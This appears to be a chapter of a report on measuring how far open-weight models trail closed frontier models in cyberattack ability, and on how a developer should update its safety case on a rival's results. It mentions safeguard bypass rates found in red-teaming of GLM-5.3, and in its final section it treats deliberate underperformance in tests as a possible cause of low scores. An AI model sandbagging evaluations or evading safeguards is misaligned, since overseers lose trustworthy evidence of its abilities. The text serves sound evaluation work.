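AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the fullest public comparison of open-weight and closed models in this field. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. It compared them with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

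The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, or working out how a program works without seeing its source code. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then compared the models' average success rates.

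At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. A limit of 2.5 million tokens could have hidden differences between models that make good use of longer runs, so AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

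The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not at the frontier of cyber ability.

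V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse than a weaker model of about the same age on the long attack. Its narrow-task score alone would have led readers to badly overrate it as an attacker. AISI can't tell from the runs whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The difference matters to an attacker, who could supply the plan more easily than the skill.

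AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trail the closed frontier in cyber by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag on the long attack. That lag must be more than seven months, because the model that beat V4-Pro was itself behind the frontier.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task to GLM-5.2's $6.12, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 to V4-Pro's $0.28. (AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so what it really paid may differ.)

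Equal token limits therefore mean very unequal spending. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. If V4-Pro had a 3% chance of completing the attack each time (an invented figure), 71 independent runs would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Real runs aren't independent, because a model that lacks some skill will keep stalling at the same step. Even so, a cheap model's average result can understate what an attacker could achieve by running it many times.

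AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly, and the true lag may be a little shorter. It also notes that the ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Because it has only a few ranges, AISI treats their results as weaker evidence than results from the narrow tasks. It warns against drawing conclusions about abilities outside cyber, so the study can't help assess an inability claim about biological weapons. AISI did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

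### One number for many abilities

CAISI combines many test results into a single number per model with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's probability of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's published scale, 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, so it solves the task about 71% of the time.

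The formula assumes that a model which is better at one task is better at all of them. V4-Pro's results don't fit this assumption well, and neither do those of the strongest closed models in CAISI's own tests. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a set of capture-the-flag problems, 70.5% to 65.6%, but lost 40.7% to 57.2% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. A single scale is still a reasonable way to decide whether B's model belongs on A's list of comparable models, but it can't replace running the 50 tasks.

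Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the same split between short and long tasks. GLM-5.2 did well on narrow tasks but solved none of the multi-stage attacks in the CyScenarioBench suite. It often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in, then failed to complete the attack.

### The same task or an easier one

A comparison can also mislead if one model gets an easier version of the other's task. The risk is greatest when someone reports that a small open-weight model has reproduced the security findings of a much larger one. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. To match that, another model has to start from the same place, with a whole program and no hint of where the flaw is. If testers give it the faulty function and ask what is wrong, they have already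 done most of the searching. They also need to test it on functions that have no flaws, because a model that calls every function vulnerable will correctly flag all the flawed ones.

The easier result still has some value, because an attacker could write a program that feeds a small model one function at a time, and the two together might find many vulnerabilities. But that ability would belong to the whole system, so testers should run the system on complete programs and count its false alarms before comparing it with Mythos Preview.

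ExploitBench gives the model a version of the software with a known vulnerability, along with the patch that fixes it. A high score therefore shows that a model can exploit flaws, but says very little about whether it can find them. A's claim covers both skills, so B's success on a test like this would count only against the part about exploiting flaws.

Press reports on GLM-5.2 show how such distinctions get lost. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said the model rivaled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working as an agent, and cited evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* read the same evaluations more narrowly, as showing that GLM-5.2 was competitive at certain kinds of vulnerability detection and security investigation. That is far from parity with the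 Mythos models at writing exploits or discovering unknown flaws unaided. CAISI's figures support eWeek's reading, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, about half the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### Newer open-weight models

The evidence on GLM-5.2 was soon out of date. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and a week later the British and American institutes published a joint preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), which found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading US models. On "The Last Ones" Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best US models did so on 20 tasks on average.

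However, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in one of its ten runs. The best closed models did so in six or seven runs out of ten. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps, taken alone, would suggest that it could get only about halfway. The institutes concluded that the model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it initial access. If they had stopped after five runs, they would have had an even chance of missing the one success.

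The assessment had to rely on few tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and its overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. The result is also hard to convert into a time lag. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models, without naming them. Readers can see that the gap is wide, but they can't look up when closed models first scored 32%.

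Irregular tested its own copy of Kimi K3, which produced the first verified solution by an open-weight model on CyScenarioBench. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark at the end of 2025, and closed models began to succeed in early 2026. Kimi K3 still produced no verified result in open-ended research on real targets, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

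In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with its own benchmark figures. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. A headline that used only one of these results could have put Z.ai either ahead or behind. Later tests still supported the claim that GLM-5.3 was a strong model, so A should not dismiss a rival's announcement just because the rival chose what to put in it.

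Axios noted that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model scored 7 points above GLM-5.2 on a general index of nine evaluations, and Z.ai's own tests showed the biggest gains in cybersecurity and in coding as an agent. The GLM-5.2 results that CAISI published in early July were a poor guide to what Z.ai's next model could do in mid-August. A low score for an open-weight model should therefore be reported with its date, and A should test again when a new version appears.

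Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the launch figures until the weights came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reported that the model was level with Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges with stronger defenses. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July, while the capabilities anyone could download had improved a great deal.

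AISI tested the two models on nearly equal terms. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both ran in the same agent set-up, with the same security tools and no internet access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, which refused nothing. On one of the ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. It is fair to call these results "comparable", but they don't show that the open-weight model is the better attacker.

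### How long the lag is

Other estimates of the lag are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI and found GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's trends report used outside data and put the lag in general ability at four to eight months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts GLM-5.2 six months behind in general ability but only four in cyber.

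| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | none (below Sonnet 4.5) | over 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | all cyber tests combined | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
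| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | all subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | index of cyber ability | closed frontier | 6–7 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | three new cyber ranges | Mythos 5 | 4 to launch, 5 to weights |

The lags in the table vary as much with the choice of test as with the model. GLM-5.2's lag ranges from four to almost seven months, depending on the test. A developer that wants to seem far ahead can quote the lag on long attacks, and one that wants to argue that everyone already has the ability can quote the lag on narrow tasks. A should use the lag on the test closest to the harm in its claim.

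These figures also can't show how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, because that depends on models nobody has released yet. They show only the age of the closed model that the newest open-weight model has caught up with.

### When developers test each other's models

A developer's test of its own model may differ from a rival's test of another model in any of the ways above. Developers can reduce these differences by testing each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. The tests mainly examined how the models behaved, such as whether they deceived or went along with misuse, and focused much less on the upper limit of their dangerous skills. The exercise showed that competitors can cooperate on testing, but it did not check either company's claims about what its models cannot do.

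A developer can test a rival's open-weight model without the rival's permission. Anthropic did this with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and published the results in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits autonomously, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits commercially from a finding that GLM-5.3 is dangerous and poorly guarded. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the work, and CAISI had rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days before Anthropic published.

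Closed models are harder to test on equal terms. A competitor will rarely get a version with the safeguards off, and without one it can't separate refusal from inability. It also knows less than the model's own developer about which prompts and tools produce the best results, so it is likely to underrate the model. And if A sends B its 50 tasks, B may train its next model on them.

An outside evaluator can avoid most of this. If B's model is closed, A can ask the evaluator that already holds A's tasks to run them on an unguarded version of B's model, without showing B the tasks or giving A the model. B has to agree, and it may see little reason to help a competitor check its safety case. If B refuses, A has to work with a published score from a set-up it can't fully reproduce.

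## From another model's score to a probability about one's own

Once A has a score for B's model that it trusts, it has to decide how much that score should change its view of its own model. B's model solved 31 of the 50 industrial-control tasks and A's solved 4. A could use many models' results to estimate what a model with the same general ability as its own should score, then check whether its model falls short. Or it could start with the probability it had given to its tests missing an ability, and revise that probability now that B's model has succeeded.

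### Predicting one skill from general ability

A developer that trains the same design at several sizes usually finds that performance rises predictably with training compute. These scaling laws transfer poorly between developers, because some get more ability from the same compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a way around this problem without training any new models. They collected the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and looked for a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the differences.

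Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the test scores that best separates the models, then a second one that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance (a measure of how spread out the models' scores are), and the first three together for about 97%. They interpreted the first component as general ability because it includes all the tests. The next two emphasize reasoning and programming.

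A model's scores on these components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, then predict its success rate p on some other task through an S-shaped curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃.

The constants α and β come from models already tested on that task. Within each family, the component scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but each family has its own line, so two models with equal compute can differ in ability. On this account, two models with equal component scores should do about equally well on the new task, whoever made them. A needs something like this assumption to learn anything from B.

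Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly with scale, its predictions were much better than those based on training compute. It also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of agents (models that act over many steps) from the results of much weaker models, relying heavily on programming scores. This matters here because most cyberattacks are agent work, which the general benchmarks A can look up mostly don't test.

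In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used data on 38 models to predict newer models' scores on six benchmarks from relationships fitted to older ones. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they predicted from the general component of the other five benchmarks, 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date. Parameter count is also a weak guide. In one study that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, it explained only 25% of the variance in general ability. These figures support A's choice of general benchmark level as the main test of whether a rival is comparable.

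The method is less accurate at forecasting the performance of models that don't exist yet. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, with a simple set-up and 66% with a strong one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out three months after that date and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, became the first model to complete every task. Pimpale and colleagues had to estimate future general ability from release dates. They also left out gains from extra computation at the time of use, and warned that this might make their forecast too conservative. A has an easier problem, since both its own model and B's already exist and A can measure their general ability.

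### What a general score leaves out

A can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, rather than build its own measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It fits a curve to each benchmark, with a difficulty and a steepness, so that scores on a few benchmarks are enough to place a model on the scale. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model. It also publishes scores for single fields. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make an open-weight rival look closer to A's model than it is.

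How much of the variation in scores one factor explains depends on which benchmarks are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only about half in a similar analysis of the more varied data behind the index, which include computer use, video and factory-building games. Pairs of benchmarks still rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a mean of 0.79, with a positive correlation for every pair.

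These correlations make the general factor look more useful to A than it is. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate if the sample runs from 2019 to 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between its measure of capability and release date, and says that almost any competent measure would pass such a check. But A wants to compare models from the same few months. Suppose general ability explains 75% of the variance across all models, and its standard deviation among A's close rivals is a third of what it is across all models. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance from general ability falls from 75 units to about 8, while the variance from everything else stays at 25. General ability now explains 8 units out of 33, or a quarter. A's prediction is as accurate in percentage points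 as before, but most of the differences between its model and its close rivals come from things the general score does not measure.

Some of the remaining variation has a pattern. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which was only borderline significant, was associated with good results on agent tasks and poor results on vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) used a different method and similarly found that models rank much as they do overall in most subjects, but substantially differently in a smaller set.

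Even cyber ability doesn't fit a single scale, since DeepSeek V4-Pro did well on short tasks but poorly on a long attack. In biology, SecureBio has used Epoch AI's method to build an index from its own tests, which cover nine companies' models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise over successive generations. It also charts biological ability against cyber ability, and SecureBio expects biological ability to follow cyber ability. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions, so a line fitted to raw scores would partly measure how often models refuse.

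The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how uneven a leading model can be within biology. When SecureBio tested it before release, it scored 52.0% on a test of practical virology, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who took the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously beaten all the experts. On a test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, while the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it didn't refuse. GPT-5.5 also set no record on any of three tasks that required biological software or lab robots.

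Even so, the two companies rated these models differently. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology, while Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level. Each company defines its own levels, so a developer that wants to learn from a rival should use the rival's test results and ignore its official rating. It should also avoid saturated tests, because a rival's high score on a test that every recent model passes gives A almost no information. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* judged two of the three main biological benchmarks largely saturated.

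### A prediction from five models

An invented example shows what a prediction of this kind can do. Five models have taken both a general test and a broad cyber test in the same set-up:

| General score | Cyber success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 28% |
| 45 | 42% |
| 50 | 47% |
| 55 | 62% |
| 60 | 66% |

The average general score is 50 and the average cyber rate is 49%. The straight line that fits best rises 1.92 points of cyber for each point of general score:

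cyber rate = 49 + 1.92 × (general score − 50).

A's model has a general score of 52, so the line predicts 49 + 1.92 × 2, or about 53%.

The five models miss the line by between 1.8 and 3.4 points. Squaring the misses, adding them up (30.4), dividing by three and taking the square root gives a typical scatter of 3.2 points. The division is by three because the line has already used up two of the five data points' worth of information, one for its height and one for its slope. A 95% prediction interval for one new model is then

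53 ± 3.18 × 3.2 × √(1 + 1/5 + 2²/250) = 53 ± 11,

or about 42% to 64%. The 3.18 is the standard multiplier for so small a sample (with hundreds of models it would be 1.96). Under the root, the 1 stands for the new model's own scatter, and the other two terms allow for error in the line.

A score of 35% for A's model would be 18 points below the prediction and well outside the interval. The testers may have elicited its capabilities poorly, the model may have refused some tasks, or it may really be weaker at cyber than its general ability suggests, but the calculation doesn't show which.

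Five models also cannot support a precise estimate. The estimated scatter is 3.2 points, but the data are compatible at the 95% level with a true scatter anywhere from 1.8 to 12. If it were 12, a miss of 18 points or more would occur about one time in six, and A's result would be unremarkable. Five models are too few to show whether a straight line is the right shape. A straight line cannot be right everywhere, because it predicts success rates over 100% for general scores above 77, which is why Ruan and colleagues used an S-shaped curve. If three of the five models came from one developer, the sample would provide even less information than it seems to.

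A difference in set-up could invalidate the prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' own simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. That 29-point gap is larger than the whole prediction interval. If A takes the five rivals' scores from their developers' announcements and its own from a basic internal run, it should expect a shortfall of 18 points.

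### Updating on a rival's success

Often A will have only its own low score and one rival's high score, rather than results from five models that took the same test. It can then use Bayes' rule to update its prior probability based on the rival's success.

After its own testing, A's prior is a 5% chance that its model has the industrial-control skill and the tests missed it. If A's model does have the skill, A puts the probability that B, a comparable rival, would succeed at 0.8. If A's model lacks it, A puts that probability at 0.3, because B might still have acquired the skill through different data or training. All three numbers are invented.

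Of 1,000 developers in A's position, 50 would have a model with the hidden ability, and 40 of those would see a comparable rival succeed. The other 950 would have a model that lacks it, and 285 of them would see a rival succeed anyway. In total, 325 developers would see a success, and 40 of them would have a model with the ability, so B's success raises the probability that A's model has it from 5% to about 12%.

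The same calculation is quicker in odds. B's success is 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.7 times as probable if A's model has the ability as it is if the model lacks it. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by this likelihood ratio gives 2.7 to 19, which is a probability of 12%, as before.

At 12%, the odds are still about seven to one that A's claim is true. But if A's safety case tolerates at most a 10% chance of a hidden ability, it was sound until B's release and now fails. The obvious response is to test again, because a 12% chance is too weak a reason to declare the model dangerous.

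The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Prior | Rival's success 0.8 against 0.6 (ratio 1.3) | 0.8 against 0.3 (ratio 2.7) | 0.8 against 0.1 (ratio 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 12% | 30% |
| 20% | 25% | 40% | 67% |

A single rival's success gives little reason for concern to a developer that tested thoroughly and can justify a prior of 1%, but it is a serious problem for one that spent an afternoon on its tests and should start from 20%. The result depends more on the probability that a rival succeeds when A's model lacks the skill (0.3) than on the probability that it succeeds when A's model has it (0.8). Raising the 0.8 to its maximum of 1 would bring the probability that A's model has the skill only to 15%, while halving the 0.3 would bring it to 22%.

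The 0.3 is also the number A knows least about. A could estimate it from past pairs of comparable models by counting how often one model had a skill when thorough testing confirmed that the other lacked it. There are few such cases, and thorough testing of both models is rare. A should therefore use a range and write it down in advance, along with the list of comparable models.

On the same numbers, if B's model had failed the tasks, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29, and A's probability would have fallen from 5% to 1.5%. A developer that is reassured when comparable models fail also has to accept the increase in probability when one of them succeeds.

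A also has to avoid counting the same result twice. If B's model is one of the five A used to fit its regression line, that model's success has already raised what A expects of its own model. If A set its prior after noticing an 18-point shortfall from that line, it can't also multiply by the full 2.7.

### Related rivals and weaker rivals

Suppose a second comparable rival, from developer C, also solves the tasks. If its success were independent of B's, given the facts about A's model, A would multiply its odds by 2.7 again, raising its probability from 12% to 27%.

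But if B and C distilled their models from the same teacher, C's success was nearly certain once B had succeeded. Suppose the probability of C's success, given B's, was 0.95 if A's model has the skill and 0.9 if it doesn't. The second likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.9, or 1.06, and A's probability rises from 12.3% to 12.9%. Even ten models distilled from that teacher would hardly raise it further. Most rivals fall between this case and full independence. Unrelated developers read the same papers, train on much of the same web text and may buy practice tasks from the same suppliers, so A should seldom multiply by the full ratio for a second success.

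A success by a generally weaker rival is stronger evidence that A's model has the skill. It suggests that the skill takes less general ability than A had assumed, and less than A's model has. A weaker rival is less likely to succeed whether or not A's model has the skill, but its chances fall further if A's model lacks it. If the rival's probability of success is 0.6 when A's model has the skill and 0.1 when it doesn't, the ratio is 6 and A's estimate rises from 5% to 24%. For a much stronger rival, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.6, and A's estimate rises only to 8%, because stronger models can be expected to do things that A's can't.

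A weaker rival's success is less informative if its developer trained it intensively on industrial software, because it could well succeed whether or not A's model can. If its probability of success is 0.6 when A's model can do the task and 0.4 when it can't, A's estimate would reach only 7%. A general score can't show whether the rival is a specialist, so A has to find out how the other developer trained it or, failing that, whether it is also unusually strong at related skills.

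### Two advances in one month

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made large advances in cyber ability at almost the same time, so this reasoning can be tested on a real case. AISI tested both Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centers on industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers,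 so the result is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished it in 6 of 10. It also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. On AISI's six longest narrow tasks, each of which should take an expert eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded every time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

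In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially beat that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the released version of Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5).

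Suppose a third developer, D, has a model of about the same general level and claims that the model cannot carry out a long attack unaided. D first has to decide whether the results from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are two independent pieces of evidence or one. It is very unlikely that OpenAI copied Mythos Preview directly. SecureBio was already testing pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on April 2, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so OpenAI had no public Mythos outputs to train on.

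A common cause is much more plausible. Both companies may have reached a level of general ability at which long attacks become feasible, or both may have adopted similar training on long agent tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes both models as general-purpose and trained for a wide range of tasks, which favors explanations that would also apply to D. With the same invented prior of 5% for D, the ratio of 2.7 for the first success, and probabilities of 0.85 and 0.55 for the second, the result is about 18%, between the 12% for one success and the 27% for two independent ones.

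Real third developers' results roughly fit this modest figure. Epoch AI lists results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and confirmed with Irregular that different companies' figures are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, before the April advances, so Muse Spark is the better comparison. Its zero suggests that a major developer's model could lack an ability that two other developers' models had, unless Meta's own testers missed it, which is the possibility D is worried about.

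Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", close to Opus 4.6's result from before the April advances. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason for the gap. Moonshot did not match the Mythos models on AISI's ranges until October, with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

So the two successes in April were a good sign that other developers would have a model that could succeed within months, but a much weaker sign that their existing models already could. D's claim is about an existing model. If D planned to rely on the same claim for its next model, it had far more reason to doubt it than the 18% suggests. Three models are too few to estimate the 0.3 from, and nobody outside Meta has shown how hard Meta's testers tried.

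The newer version of Mythos Preview has the same public name as the earlier one, but its success rate on "The Last Ones" was 6 in 10, up from 3 in 10. AISI notes that later versions of one model can change AISI's estimates of what the best models can do. Epoch AI attributes some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to people comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. D should record which version of a rival model it is updating on and which version of its own model it tested.

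### Different recipes and uneven abilities

D can object to all of this on the grounds that its model differs from B's and Anthropic's. Developers use different data and practice tasks, and models of equal general ability can differ widely in a particular skill. If so, a rival's success mostly reflects what the rival trained for.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well a model does at everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" one, skills are mostly unrelated, but benchmark scores still rise together because customers want all of the skills and every developer pays for them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the two worlds have opposite implications for D. If the world is deep, a rival's success shows that this level of general ability is enough, and D's model has it. In a contingent world,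 the success shows that someone paid for that skill, and D knows whether it did too.

Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models turned out unexceptional at advanced math. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence. Some of the cyber results point the same way. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 made some of its biggest gains in cybersecurity after Z.ai had it practice cyber tasks. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but Epoch AI could not establish how large an advance it was at finding vulnerabilities, because companies were also spending far more to find them. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw.

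However, general scores predict scores on tests left out of the fit to within about seven points in Pimpale and colleagues' data. This could happen even if each skill depended only on what the developer invested in, as long as every developer invested in the same things. But dangerous cyber skills are close to ones that every developer does invest in, such as reading code, fixing bugs and keeping a long task on track. It would be surprising if a model that was excellent at all of these were hopeless at cyberattacks. The argument is weaker for a skill that few customers pay for, such as troubleshooting lab work with dangerous viruses, and weaker still if the developer has filtered the relevant material out of the model's training data.

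The objection is therefore partly right, and the estimate should reflect it. A developer that believes training recipes matter a great deal should raise from 0.3 to 0.5 or 0.6 the probability that a rival would succeed even if the developer's own model lacks the skill. At 0.5 the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and a prior of 5% rises to 8%. Dismissing the rival's result completely would mean assuming that success was equally likely either way, so that one model's result is no evidence about another of the same general ability, and none of the evidence on how benchmarks relate supports that assumption.

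A developer's own low score is also weaker evidence of what its model can't do if models can be good at one part of hacking and poor at another. D's failure on long simulated attacks doesn't prove that its model can't find vulnerabilities, and A's 4 out of 50 covers only the skills that those 50 tasks test. A and D should each keep a separate claim, prior and list of rival results for finding flaws, for exploiting them and for carrying out a whole attack.

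## Finding out why one's own model scores lower

At 12%, developer A has good reason to retest its model, but it also needs to know which explanations to test for. Its model solved 4 of the 50 industrial-control tasks, while B's solved 31. A's model may really be worse at this kind of work. It may have the ability, but A's testers may have failed to bring it out, which is called weak elicitation. It may be deliberately failing tasks in tests that it could do. Or B's score may be inflated.

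A's claim still holds if the difference is real or B's score is wrong, but it is in doubt if the cause is weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance. Goemans and colleagues use "defeater" for a reason why evidence may fail to support a claim, and they want developers to state defeaters explicitly in the safety case. Several explanations can be true together, since a weaker model can also be badly tested. A should therefore estimate how much of the 27-task gap each explanation accounts for.

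The explanations predict different results when A changes the test:

| Explanation | A's model in B's set-up | A's model after a little fine-tuning | B's model on fresh, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | rises slightly | rises slightly | stays high |
| Weak elicitation | rises a lot | rises a lot | stays high |
| Deliberate underperformance | may stay low | rises sharply | stays high |
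| Inflated rival score | rises slightly | rises slightly | falls |

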